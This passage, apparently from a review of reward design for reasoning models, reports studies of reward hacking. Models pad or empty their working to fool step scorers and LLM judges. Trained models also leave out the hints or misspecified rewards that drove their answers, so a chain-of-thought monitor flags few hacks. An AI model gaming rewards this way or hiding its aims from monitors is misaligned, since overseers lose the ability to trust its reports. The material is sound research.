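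Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. If $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w \end{cases}$$

In the example, every step up to and including the mistake gets −0.4, even if the step is empty. Empty steps after the mistake get no reward.

Cheng and colleagues didn't need to rewrite the training program, because they could get nearly the same result by reweighting the scores before adding them up:

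$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The lowest score gets the largest weight, and a smaller $T$ brings the sum closer to the minimum. They set $T$ to 0.1, where the five empty steps raise the total only from −0.400 to −0.397. If $T$ were 1, the same steps would raise it from 0.01 to 0.18, which would again reward padding.

With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, even when the reward also included answer checks on a tenth of the problems. By step 80, the model's average on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. With minimum-based credit, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

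### Three ways to exploit the scorer

Cheng and colleagues describe three hacks. The first, thinking at length without solving the problem, came from summing the step scores. When asked to compute an expression of sines and cosines, a model wrote seven steps with headings such as "Simplify the Expression by Combining Constant Terms". It listed identities it could use but never put any numbers into them.

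Another model learned to write everything as one step. The program started a new step at each blank line, and one version subtracted a baseline, the average score per step, from every step's score. Suppose the baseline is 0.1 and two responses each have reweighted scores adding up to 0.5. A response with ten steps ends up with −0.5, while a response with one step gets 0.4. The model therefore stopped leaving blank lines. In one example, it works through a geometry problem in one long block and gets the square root of 545, when the correct length is 30. Setting the baseline per token instead of per step avoided this.

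In the third hack, the model wrote no real steps. It replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the response empty. The scorer rates each step using only the text so far, whether or not more steps follow, so it gave these replies high scores. Using the lowest step score as the reward doesn't prevent this, because a response with one inoffensive step has no bad step to lower its reward. When step scores were the only reward, this hack took over at about training step 270, and Cheng and colleagues saw it in every such run. They could detect it because they also recorded how many answers were correct. Without correct answers to check against, they would have seen only a rising reward.

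To address this, they checked the answers to about 800 of the 8,000 training problems and used only step scores for the rest. The table gives average accuracy on the five tests.

| Model | Before training | Correct answers only | Step scores only | Step scores, with answers for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

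The mixed reward did best on all three models, although it used a tenth as many answers as training on correct answers alone. The largest lead, 5 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is the least convincing because it comes almost entirely from the AMC test, where the mixed version got nine more of the 40 problems right. On the other four tests its average lead was 0.6 points. The leads of 3.8 and 2.7 points for the other two models are spread over more tests. Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which matters most for the version with step scores only, since it has to be stopped before the hack takes over.

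They also found that training with step scores reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps. The overall saving in compute and human work is less than 70%, because the scorer is another 7-billion-parameter model that has to process every response, and people had to label its training data.

Even the mixed reward could fail. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B with the step scores doubled, accuracy had collapsed by step 365. Up to step 360, no response with a correct answer had been highly repetitive. At step 361, long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer began to appear, and both the answer check and the scorer accepted them. Cheng and colleagues tried giving repetitive responses no credit for a correct answer, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which their program couldn't detect. The scorer's training data had contained no such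 repetition.

### Language models as judges

A designer can also ask a general language model to act as the scorer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that see the question, a reference answer and the model's response, and reply YES or NO. These judges compare the response with a known answer rather than score individual steps, which ought to make their task easier.

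A collapsed training run prompted the study. The model in training ended up writing responses of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no reasoning or answer after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, marked these responses as correct.

Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such empty responses to a range of judges. Some were openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. The table shows the share of problems on which each judge accepted "Thought process:" as correct, and its average acceptance rate across all ten responses and five sets of problems.

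| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Average for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 86.5% | 88.7% | 91.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.9% | 87.8% | 82.3% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 22.3% | 1.5% | 14.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.6% | 23.8% | 34.4% | 12.4% |
| o1 | 34.0% | 10.8% | 1.4% | 6.0% |

A low average can hide a serious weakness. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of MATH problems. A model in training can settle on whichever trick its judge accepts most often. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have different weaknesses.

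Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models accepted fairly few empty responses and agreed well with GPT-4o's verdicts, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted more empty responses. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72B model's average false acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

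Removing the question from the judge's prompt usually worked much better. The 72B model's average fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, and from 51.4% to 4.9% on one of two general reasoning sets. Perhaps a judge that sees the question solves it, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and credits the response with that answer. On the other general reasoning set, however, the average fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge also often cannot assess general answers without the question.

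Zhao and colleagues' main remedy was to train a judge on examples of the trick. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it NO. They added these to 160,000 ordinary judgements and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the whole set. The new judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case, and its verdicts on normal responses still agreed well with people's. Most of the improvement in the average came from the ordinary judgements. An earlier judge, trained from the same model on those alone, already averaged 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. The extra examples mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

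The ten test responses were not in the new judge's training data, so it had learned more than a list of banned phrases. But resisting a fixed set of responses is easier than resisting a model that keeps trying new openings. Zhao and colleagues found more openings that fool a judge just by looking for phrases with similar meanings. "Mental process", for example, fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of GSM8K problems.

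### Process rewards that taught nothing

Step scores can also fail without any visible hack. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, trained three Qwen models with up to 3 billion parameters on two kinds of puzzle. In the first, the model works out the price of one dish from a chain of statements about restaurant prices, such as how much more two dishes cost than three others. In the second, it decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. Half the puzzles have a missing or altered link, and the correct answer to these is "Unknown" or "No".

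On the price puzzles, GRPO with a reward based on the outcome taught all three models to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for half the puzzles. Liu, Dhole and colleagues also tried scoring each step, which could reward a model for working out some of the prices along the way, but they report that no version was effective on either kind of puzzle or for any of the three models. They divided the working at sentences, line breaks or explicit step tags, and rewarded the working and the answer separately and in combination. They scored the steps with a language-model judge, a rule that checked the intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty.

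The rule that checked intermediate values is the most surprising failure, because it shouldn't have suffered from a learned scorer's mistakes. The models may have produced too few correct steps for the rewards to reinforce. Two other methods did raise accuracy, so the models could learn the task. Adding a correct worked solution to each group of responses raised the largest model's accuracy on the price puzzles from 50.0% to 65.7% and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's to 99.3%. Training first on easier puzzles raised the same two models' accuracy to 94.1% and 97.1%, respectively, but didn't help the smallest model.

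This is weaker evidence than the other experiments provide. The researchers describe the process rewards in part of an appendix and give no scores, so a reader can't tell how close any version came to working or how carefully they tuned it. They also observe that any plausible reward was specific to one kind of puzzle. A designer would therefore have to build a new one for each task, whereas the same check on the final answer works for many tasks.

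### When step scores have helped

Step scores have helped in training when extra steps couldn't keep raising the reward and the designer also checked at least some of the answers. Both successful examples come from mathematics and use Qwen models. Because these models can improve even under a random reward, comparing the results with training that rewards only correct answers is more informative than comparing them with the starting model. Step scores beat answer-only training by a fraction of a point with Clip and Delta and by a few points with PURE. DeepSeek had step scores available but decided against using them for R1.

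A more accurate scorer may help training less than expected. Cheng and colleagues' scorer beat the previous best result on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, but still gave high marks to the response "Thank you." The test contains attempted solutions, so it doesn't measure how a scorer treats responses like this. Liu, Xu and colleagues report in their survey that many scorers become less accurate on unfamiliar problems or styles of working, and that accuracy on standard tests may not predict how useful a scorer will be in training. Reinforcement learning makes the loss of accuracy worse because it changes the style of the working during training. Cheng and colleagues suggest retraining the scorer alongside the model, using the model's latest responses.

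Where a program can easily check every answer, a gain of a point or two may not justify adding a second model and collecting labels for it. Step scores are easier to justify in subjects where answers are hard to check. PURE offers some support for this, since it needed answers to only 800 of its 8,000 problems, but its scorer had learned from human labels on the same kind of mathematics.

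## Experiments that test whether the model uses the working it shows

A process reward model can score whether a step is sound, but not whether the reasoning model used that step to reach its answer. A reasoning model can produce a sound argument for an answer that was already determined before it wrote the argument.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The researchers used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the model's final answer from its internal activity. Before the model had written any working, the probe predicted option B with over 90% confidence. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. The written comparison looks careful, but it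 seems to have had no effect on the choice.

### Measuring causal importance

To calculate causal importance, Yu and colleagues interrupt the model after every token of its working and average the gap between the probability of its original answer at that point and the probability after the full working:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(p_k,\; p_T\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the working, and $p_k$ is the probability of the original answer after the first $k$ tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. With logarithms to base 2, it ranges from 0, when the probabilities are equal, to 1, when one probability is 0 and the other is 1.

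Suppose two models both answer 408 to 17 × 24, and we interrupt each at four points.

| Share of the working kept | Probability of 408, model A | Probability of 408, model B |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| One half | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Three quarters | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| All | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| **Causal importance** | **0.42** | **0.002** |

Models A and B could show identical working, even though A needs it to reach 408 and B already assigns the answer a probability close to 1 after a quarter of the text.

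The score also depends on when the model reaches its final answer. If it works out 408 in the first quarter of its text and spends the rest checking, most of the comparisons show no difference, even though the model needed the first quarter to get the answer.

The other measure is sufficiency. A second model answers from the working in each response, once with the question and once without it, and sufficiency is the share of responses for which the two answers match. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the second model. Repeating the test with GPT-4.1-mini gave nearly the same scores, with a correlation of 0.97.

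Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is valid. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. The model took the sixth root of the product and tested nearby numbers until some matched. The paper's automatic judge classified 8.2% to 44.1% of the correct answers from recent large models as relying on shortcuts like this, such as searching or guessing. The working in such answers can be complete and essential to the result without showing the skill the question was meant to test.

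### Outcome rewards on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle, including matrix operations, geometry and small sudokus, with 20,000 examples of each. They prompted the model to reason before answering but rewarded it only for its answer.

| | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which it fell | 19 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Correlation between its values before and after training | 0.40 | 0.62 |
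| Correlation between its change and the gain in accuracy | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.57 |

On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so interrupting the model hardly affected its answer. Training mostly preserved the initial differences between tasks, so where the model already wrote clear working and used it, it tended to keep doing so. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

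To find out whether the working helped, the researchers trained the model again on the same tasks but told it to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained without working was about 5 points more accurate on average. On tasks where at least one measure had ended higher, the model trained with working was 18 points more accurate. This supports the two measures, since scores were higher on the tasks where working improved accuracy.

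Some of the unused working was nearly empty. For mini sudoku, the model stated the rules and wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers, then gave its answer without deducing any of them. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, another number puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", copied from the placeholder in the prompt.

GRPO's averaging over tokens doesn't seem to be why the working is uninformative. Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen models on five tasks with a variant of GRPO from Zichen Liu and colleagues that doesn't divide by length, and the working was just as uninformative.

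Outcome rewards don't always have this effect. Training on the hardest problems in MATH raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The model needed several steps to solve these problems, so using its working could help it more.

However, their example from MATH shows that wrong working could still get a good score. The problem asks for the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le -|x| + 3$. The region is a square with an area of 4.5. After training, the model described a triangle with the wrong corners, calculated its area as ½ × 6 × 1.5, and also got 4.5. A second model could easily get 4.5 from that calculation, so the working would probably pass the sufficiency test. The outcome reward would also give the response full marks.

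### Starting from a few expert solutions

The model may have written poor working because it rarely produced anything better for training to reinforce. To test this, Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to solve examples step by step, as if teaching a student, and trained their model to imitate o3-mini's working but not its final answers. They then ran the usual reinforcement learning with outcome rewards.

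| Expert solutions | Final causal importance | Final sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Even a handful of expert solutions made a large difference, and the model kept improving on both measures while the reward depended only on answers. Accuracy also rose, levelling off at about 30% without expert solutions and reaching roughly 50% to 63% with larger numbers of them.

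An outcome reward can therefore sustain useful working once the model produces it often enough. But the gain in accuracy doesn't show that relying on its working is better in itself, because the examples also taught the model how a stronger model solves these puzzles.

### Rewarding the two measures directly

Yu and colleagues then tried to improve the working without expert solutions, by adding one of the measures to the reward:

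$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

SR is 1 if the working passes the sufficiency test and 0 if it fails. To save computing time, the experiments used ten cuts to calculate causal importance instead of one after every token. A weight of 1 worked best for both measures. Rewarding either measure raised it and generally raised the other too, with accuracy similar to that of training on outcomes alone. Three more runs that rewarded causal importance with a weight of 0.8 also ended with similar accuracy, although the outcome-only model learned faster early on. The sufficiency runs were not repeated in this way because running the second model took too many resources.

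When asked to rotate a small matrix by 810 degrees, the model trained only on outcomes described the method in general terms. The model rewarded for sufficiency wrote out the transposed matrix, reversed each row and reached the correct result.

The researchers foresaw that a model could earn the sufficiency reward simply by repeating each question in its working. Suppose the working for 17 × 24 is "I need to multiply 17 by 24." The second model can calculate 408 from this sentence without seeing the question, so the working passes even though it contains no reasoning.

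A stricter measure, SR–, tests whether sufficiency improved only because the working repeats the question. It deletes both the answer and any paraphrases of the question from the working. Sufficiency still rose under SR–, so repetition doesn't explain the whole improvement. A separate check by a language model also found more concrete steps and calculations, though less varied vocabulary than after training on expert solutions.

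SR– misses some problems. In one response from the model rewarded for sufficiency, a hexadecimal calculation produces a large positive number, but the model answers −10. The sufficiency formula compares the second model's two answers with each other, not with the original answer. If the second model follows the calculation to the same positive number both times, the response passes.

Causal importance has a different loophole, because a model can raise it by making its answer hard to predict. Suppose a model picks an arbitrary number and reveals it only in the last tenth of its working. If the probability of that number is 1% before the reveal and 98% after it, causal importance is about 0.80. On a problem it never solves, the model would score higher by doing this than by sticking to one wrong guess.

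In one published example, the model rewarded for causal importance had to find the smallest number of swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It wrote two lists of about 20 three-digit numbers, showed no calculation that could have produced them, and answered 557. The answer may well have depended on the lists, but they had no clear connection to the problem.

With a bonus weight of 1, a wrong answer with sufficient working earns as much as a right answer with insufficient working. A bonus this large carries no mathematical guarantee of accuracy, but accuracy held up in these runs. On tasks the model could almost never solve, neither bonus reliably improved accuracy.

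### What models leave out

The working a model shows can affect its answer and still leave out an important reason for it. A common test for such omissions adds a hint to the question, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time, according to Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Pan and colleagues report that training on outcomes made models more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off well before the working became reliable. When training taught a model to exploit a misleading signal more often, the model didn't become more likely to mention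 the signal.

The early improvement may not occur in every setting. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness generally fell during reinforcement learning in models that take both images and text.

Working that doesn't mention a hint can still affect the answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) collected 40 responses in which a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first part of each response into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more text they copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, and the effect usually built up gradually. The hint had influenced the answer partly through many small choices in the working, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had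 seen a hint.

### When the reward contradicts the task

Hints are easy to study because a reader knows what to look for. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) created the problem through training rather than hints. For each of three tasks, they wrote a true reward that matched the instructions and a wrong reward that favoured different behaviour. Both rewards scored the final output, not the content of the working.

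| Task | True reward | Wrong reward | Responses that followed the wrong reward after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a response within a word limit | Within the limit | Over the limit | 100% |
| Score two equally good responses | Equal scores | 0.9 for the response from Google's Gemini, 0.1 for the one from Anthropic's Claude | 93–100% |
| Write a program that passes all tests | Passes all ten | Passes at least one but not all | 59–67% |

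The experiment used three models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI and Nemotron 3 Nano from NVIDIA, each trained once with each reward. The prompts were identical, so any difference between a model's two versions had to come from the reward. On average, only 5% of outputs from models trained on the true rewards met the definition of hacking, mostly in coding, where a program can fail a test by accident.

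A separate language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the instructions and the working, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task or something else. When a model trained on the wrong reward did hack, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged it only 18% of the time on average.

The reader missed so much because the models kept writing about the task in the prompt. In the word-limit task, they reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. In the scoring task, they rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response, although this determined their scores. In some training runs on the coding task, the models drafted the program in their working, where the reader could find the mistake. In others, the working shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

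A more capable reader helped only when the working contained something to find. GPT-5.6 Luna caught more than the older GPT-4.1-mini in the word-limit and coding tasks, but barely more in the scoring task.

The instructions contradict the wrong reward more sharply than usual here, so Yan and Hewitt also removed the word limit from the prompt. The reader still did poorly with two of the three models. It did better with gpt-oss-120b because that model listed many topics to cover, which suggested a long response.

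### Training with a description of the reward

Yan and Hewitt suggest that models write about whatever is in their prompt. If so, describing the actual reward in the prompt should lead them to write about the reward. But a developer who has made a mistake in the reward doesn't know what to put in the description.

Their method infers it from a first training run, in four steps:

1. During the run, collect responses to 50 questions at regular intervals, along with their rewards.
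2. Choose the five questions whose responses varied most in reward, and ask a language model to propose eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. Put each description in an untrained model's prompt, and keep the one that raises its reward most.
4. Train a fresh model with this description in the prompt for half of the responses to each question, but update the model as if the description had never been there.

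The last step teaches the model to write about the reward when it sees only the ordinary prompt. Half of the responses have to be produced without the description, because otherwise nearly all of them would mention the reward and the model would have no contrast to learn from.

The inferred descriptions were often accurate. According to one, the reward favoured "the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality". After training, a model's working for a coding problem included the line "We need to produce buggy solution".

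The reader now flagged 85% of hacking cases, up from 18%. Yan and Hewitt summarise the results with two scores that also penalise false alarms. The score for identifying which reward trained the model rose from 0.17 to 0.59, and the score for predicting which responses will hack rose from 0.13 to 0.37.

The gap between the two scores comes partly from coding tasks. A program that fails every test earns nothing under the wrong reward and doesn't count as hacking. If the model says in its working that it will write a buggy program, and that program fails every test, the reader's warning counts as a false alarm in the second score, even though the reader understood the model's aim correctly.

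Other cases were real false alarms. In the scoring task, the inferred description of the true reward was that scores should be as close as possible to a tie, whatever the quality of the responses. Models trained with this description wrote about aiming for a tie, which looked suspicious to the reader even though the models were rewarded for the intended behaviour.

The method makes hacking easier to see but doesn't stop it. The average hack rate fell only from 87% to 79%, and much of that drop came from gpt-oss-120b in the word-limit task, where hacking fell from 100% to 45%. In that case, the method did not make the working more revealing.

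Yan and Hewitt also tested whether the new working influenced the output by giving it to a model that had never learned to hack, which then wrote the final response. In coding, working from models trained with the description led to 28 points more hacking than ordinary working. In the word-limit task, excluding gpt-oss-120b, the two kinds of working had nearly the same effect. Even ordinary working made the model exceed the limit about 90% of the time, although that working contained no stated aim of doing so. Working can therefore strongly affect an output without showing a reader what is going to happen.

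### Interrupting a model creates unusual inputs

Measuring causal importance requires making a model answer partway through its working, which it would not normally do. Its answer could change because the rest of the reasoning is missing or because the interruption is unusual.

Macar and colleagues show that inserting artificial text into a model's working can distort the results of a test. They inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail in fictional scenarios. Sentences written by hand or taken from other responses usually had small and unstable effects. Sentences with a similar meaning had much larger effects when the model itself had produced them at that point in its working. A researcher who inserts handwritten sentences could therefore underestimate how much the working matters.

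Cutting text short avoids part of this problem. *LIFT* (2025), which also measures how much an answer depends on each step, points out that truncation introduces no unnatural or inconsistent step for the model to react to. But demanding an immediate answer is still unusual. Boppana and colleagues found that, in smaller models, a probe could often identify the final answer better than interrupting the model could. These models seem to have had information about the answer that they didn't use when forced to respond.

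Low scores therefore deserve more trust than high ones. If an interruption confuses a model, its answer will usually change and causal importance will look too high. It is harder to see how confusion would make the model give the same answer it would have given anyway. So the tasks on which causal importance ended near zero are better evidence than the increases Yu and colleagues obtained by rewarding it.

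Researchers can also check the result without cutting any text. They can use probes or the method described in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which uses gradients to compare how strongly an answer depends on the words of the prompt and on the words of the working.

### Easy tasks may not need any working

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which used an early version of the truncation test, points out that working can be faithful even if the model writes it after settling on an answer. Similarly, a person who already knows that 17 × 24 is 408 can honestly explain why.

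The results depended on the difficulty of the questions. Boppana and colleagues compared their probe with a second language model that read only DeepSeek-R1's working and reported when the working pointed to an answer. On MMLU, a test of mostly factual knowledge, the probe could identify DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the second model could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the second model improved together. The researchers could stop DeepSeek-R1 early and keep 97% of its accuracy on both tests, saving 68% of the tokens on MMLU and 50% on GPQA-Diamond.

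Jia and Mu found a similar pattern by changing one step in a correct solution and making the model continue from there. Google's Gemma-2-9B followed the mistake to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a collection of harder reasoning tasks. When they changed a number in multi-step arithmetic problems, it did so 64.5% of the time. (The 40.9% is probably too high. When people checked a sample of the cases counted as following the mistake on the harder tasks, they disagreed with 40% of them.)

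This test can't always distinguish ignoring a step from correcting it. On the harder tasks, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed the mistakes 16.8% of the time, much less often than Gemma, and Jia and Mu suggest that its training had taught it to check itself. A model that detects and corrects a wrong step is using its working well.

Much of the unused working in Yu and colleagues' experiments could therefore have been unnecessary, as the success of training without working also suggests. But this doesn't fully explain the results on the eight tasks for which they used expert solutions. The model trained only on outcomes reached 30% accuracy without needing its working, but it could reach 50% or more with better working. Better reasoning could have helped on these tasks, but the outcome reward hadn't led the model to produce it.

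Working that the model didn't need is still a problem for a reader who wants to know why the model gave its answer. An error in the working may have had no effect on the answer, and even if the working is flawless, the reader may learn little from it about how the model reached the answer.

### When the measure becomes the reward

A measure of how much a model uses its working becomes less informative once training rewards the model for scoring well on it. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* gave a bonus only when the answer was correct and the working was consistent with it. The bonus tended to favour easy strategies, such as following a correct caption or correct reasoning supplied in the prompt, so the model could meet both conditions without learning to tell good information from bad.

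Yu and colleagues have some evidence that their models weren't simply gaming the rewarded measure, because rewarding either causal importance or sufficiency generally raised the other too. However, longer working also scored higher on both. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, length had a correlation of 0.7 with causal importance and 0.59 with sufficiency. A reward that made the model write more might have raised both scores without improving the reasoning as much as the scores suggest. *CRoS* found the opposite problem, with models earning similar rewards while writing very little.

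Rewarding a model based on what a reader can detect in its working can also teach it to hide misbehaviour. Yan and Hewitt cite several studies in which this happened, and some developers avoid grading the working for this reason. Their method doesn't directly reward the model for being flagged or for avoiding being flagged. But it still selects for working that raises the reward, so a model could learn to write about the reward without making its working more informative in other ways.

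A designer can reduce these risks by keeping some tests out of the reward. SR– was useful because Yu and colleagues used it only to evaluate the model. If they had trained on it, they would have needed another test to detect whatever the model learned to do instead of repeating the question.

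## What developers have reported from training their own models

Most of the experiments so far used models with a few billion parameters. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model with 671 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reported on training models they later released. These reports cover training at full scale, but few include a second run that differs only in the reward.

### The two rewards for R1-Zero

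DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it examples of good reasoning beforehand. According to the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the boxed answer to a maths problem was right, or whether a program passed its tests. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between thinking tags. Neither part depended on what the reasoning contained.

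If the correctness and format rewards are each 0 or 1, a correct answer without tags gets the same total reward as a wrong answer with them. This probably did little harm, because tags are very easy to add and the format reward has no effect once every response has them.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses also grew steadily longer, although length was not part of the reward. DeepSeek attributes the growth entirely to the model's own adaptation. However, DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of 10,400, and both accuracy and response length jumped at that point. The word "wait", which DeepSeek treats as a sign of reflection, became much more common after step 8,000. The higher limit may explain part of the change.

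DeepSeek had already tried the same approach on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they didn't improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. Size can't be the only factor, because DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B this way and it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Still, a reward that fails on a small model may work on a large one, which limits what developers can predict from smaller experiments.

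### A reward for keeping to one language

R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model, trained it to imitate thousands of readable examples, and then added a language reward during reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the working in the target language}}{\text{all words of the working}}$$

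If the target language is English and 20 of 100 words are Chinese, the working scores 0.8. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward, so a response with a wrong answer could still earn it. In principle, a model could also raise the score to 0.9 by adding 100 words of English filler, without translating any of the Chinese.

To test the reward's effects, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With the reward, accuracy was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in coding. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read. The test model was about a hundredth the size of R1, so the effect on accuracy could be different at full scale.

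DeepSeek also published scores for each stage of R1's development, including on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

| Model | How DeepSeek trained it | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model, then accuracy and format rewards | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
| Dev1 | Base model, then readable examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
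| Dev2 | Dev1, then rewards including language | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | Base model, then 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Dev3, then rewards including reward models | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

R1 follows instructions far better than R1-Zero but scores 9.3 points lower on the olympiad. The language reward, the examples and the length limit might each be partly responsible for the lower score. The length limit was lower in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning than at the end of R1-Zero's. DeepSeek changed all three between the two models, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

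### What DeepSeek let its reward models read

DeepSeek didn't use trained reward models to score steps or whole answers on reasoning tasks. It found that process reward models, which score individual steps, were good at ranking finished answers but not useful enough in training to justify the extra compute. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps. DeepSeek adds that using a trained reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes more compute and complicates the training pipeline.

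DeepSeek describes these attempts without giving scores and warns that its failure doesn't rule the method out. The hacks that Gao, Cheng and their colleagues documented support DeepSeek's concern, but their remedies suggest that DeepSeek's word "inevitably" is too strong.

DeepSeek used reward models for general requests, where no program can check the answer. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model scored the whole response, including the working. R1's training could therefore penalise working for its content, and DeepSeek reports no test of how this affected the working.

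Reward hacking occurred even when the working wasn't scored. When DeepSeek trained against the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. DeepSeek limited this kind of reward to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

DeepSeek also shaped the working by choosing what R1 would imitate. It collected about 600,000 correct responses to reasoning problems and discarded those whose working mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. Some of the tidiness of R1's working therefore comes from this selection, so readers can't take that tidiness as evidence of what the rewards taught.

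R1's reward had no term for length, and DeepSeek acknowledged that the model sometimes reasoned too much about simple questions. Long outputs were still a problem almost a year later. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the newer model typically needs more tokens than Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to produce output of the same quality.

### Why OpenAI avoids grading the working

OpenAI wants to use the working to detect misbehaviour. Its paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines a model as monitorable if a monitor, such as another language model, can predict properties of its behaviour, for example whether it cheated on a task. In almost every setting tested, monitors that read the working did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers.

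OpenAI argues that ordinary training of a reasoning model should make its working informative. Because the reward depends on what follows the working, the model has no direct incentive to make the working look acceptable. Training also favours working that helps the model reach a high-scoring answer, so the considerations behind the answer should appear in the working. Penalising a model for what its working contains can teach it to leave that content out while behaving the same way.

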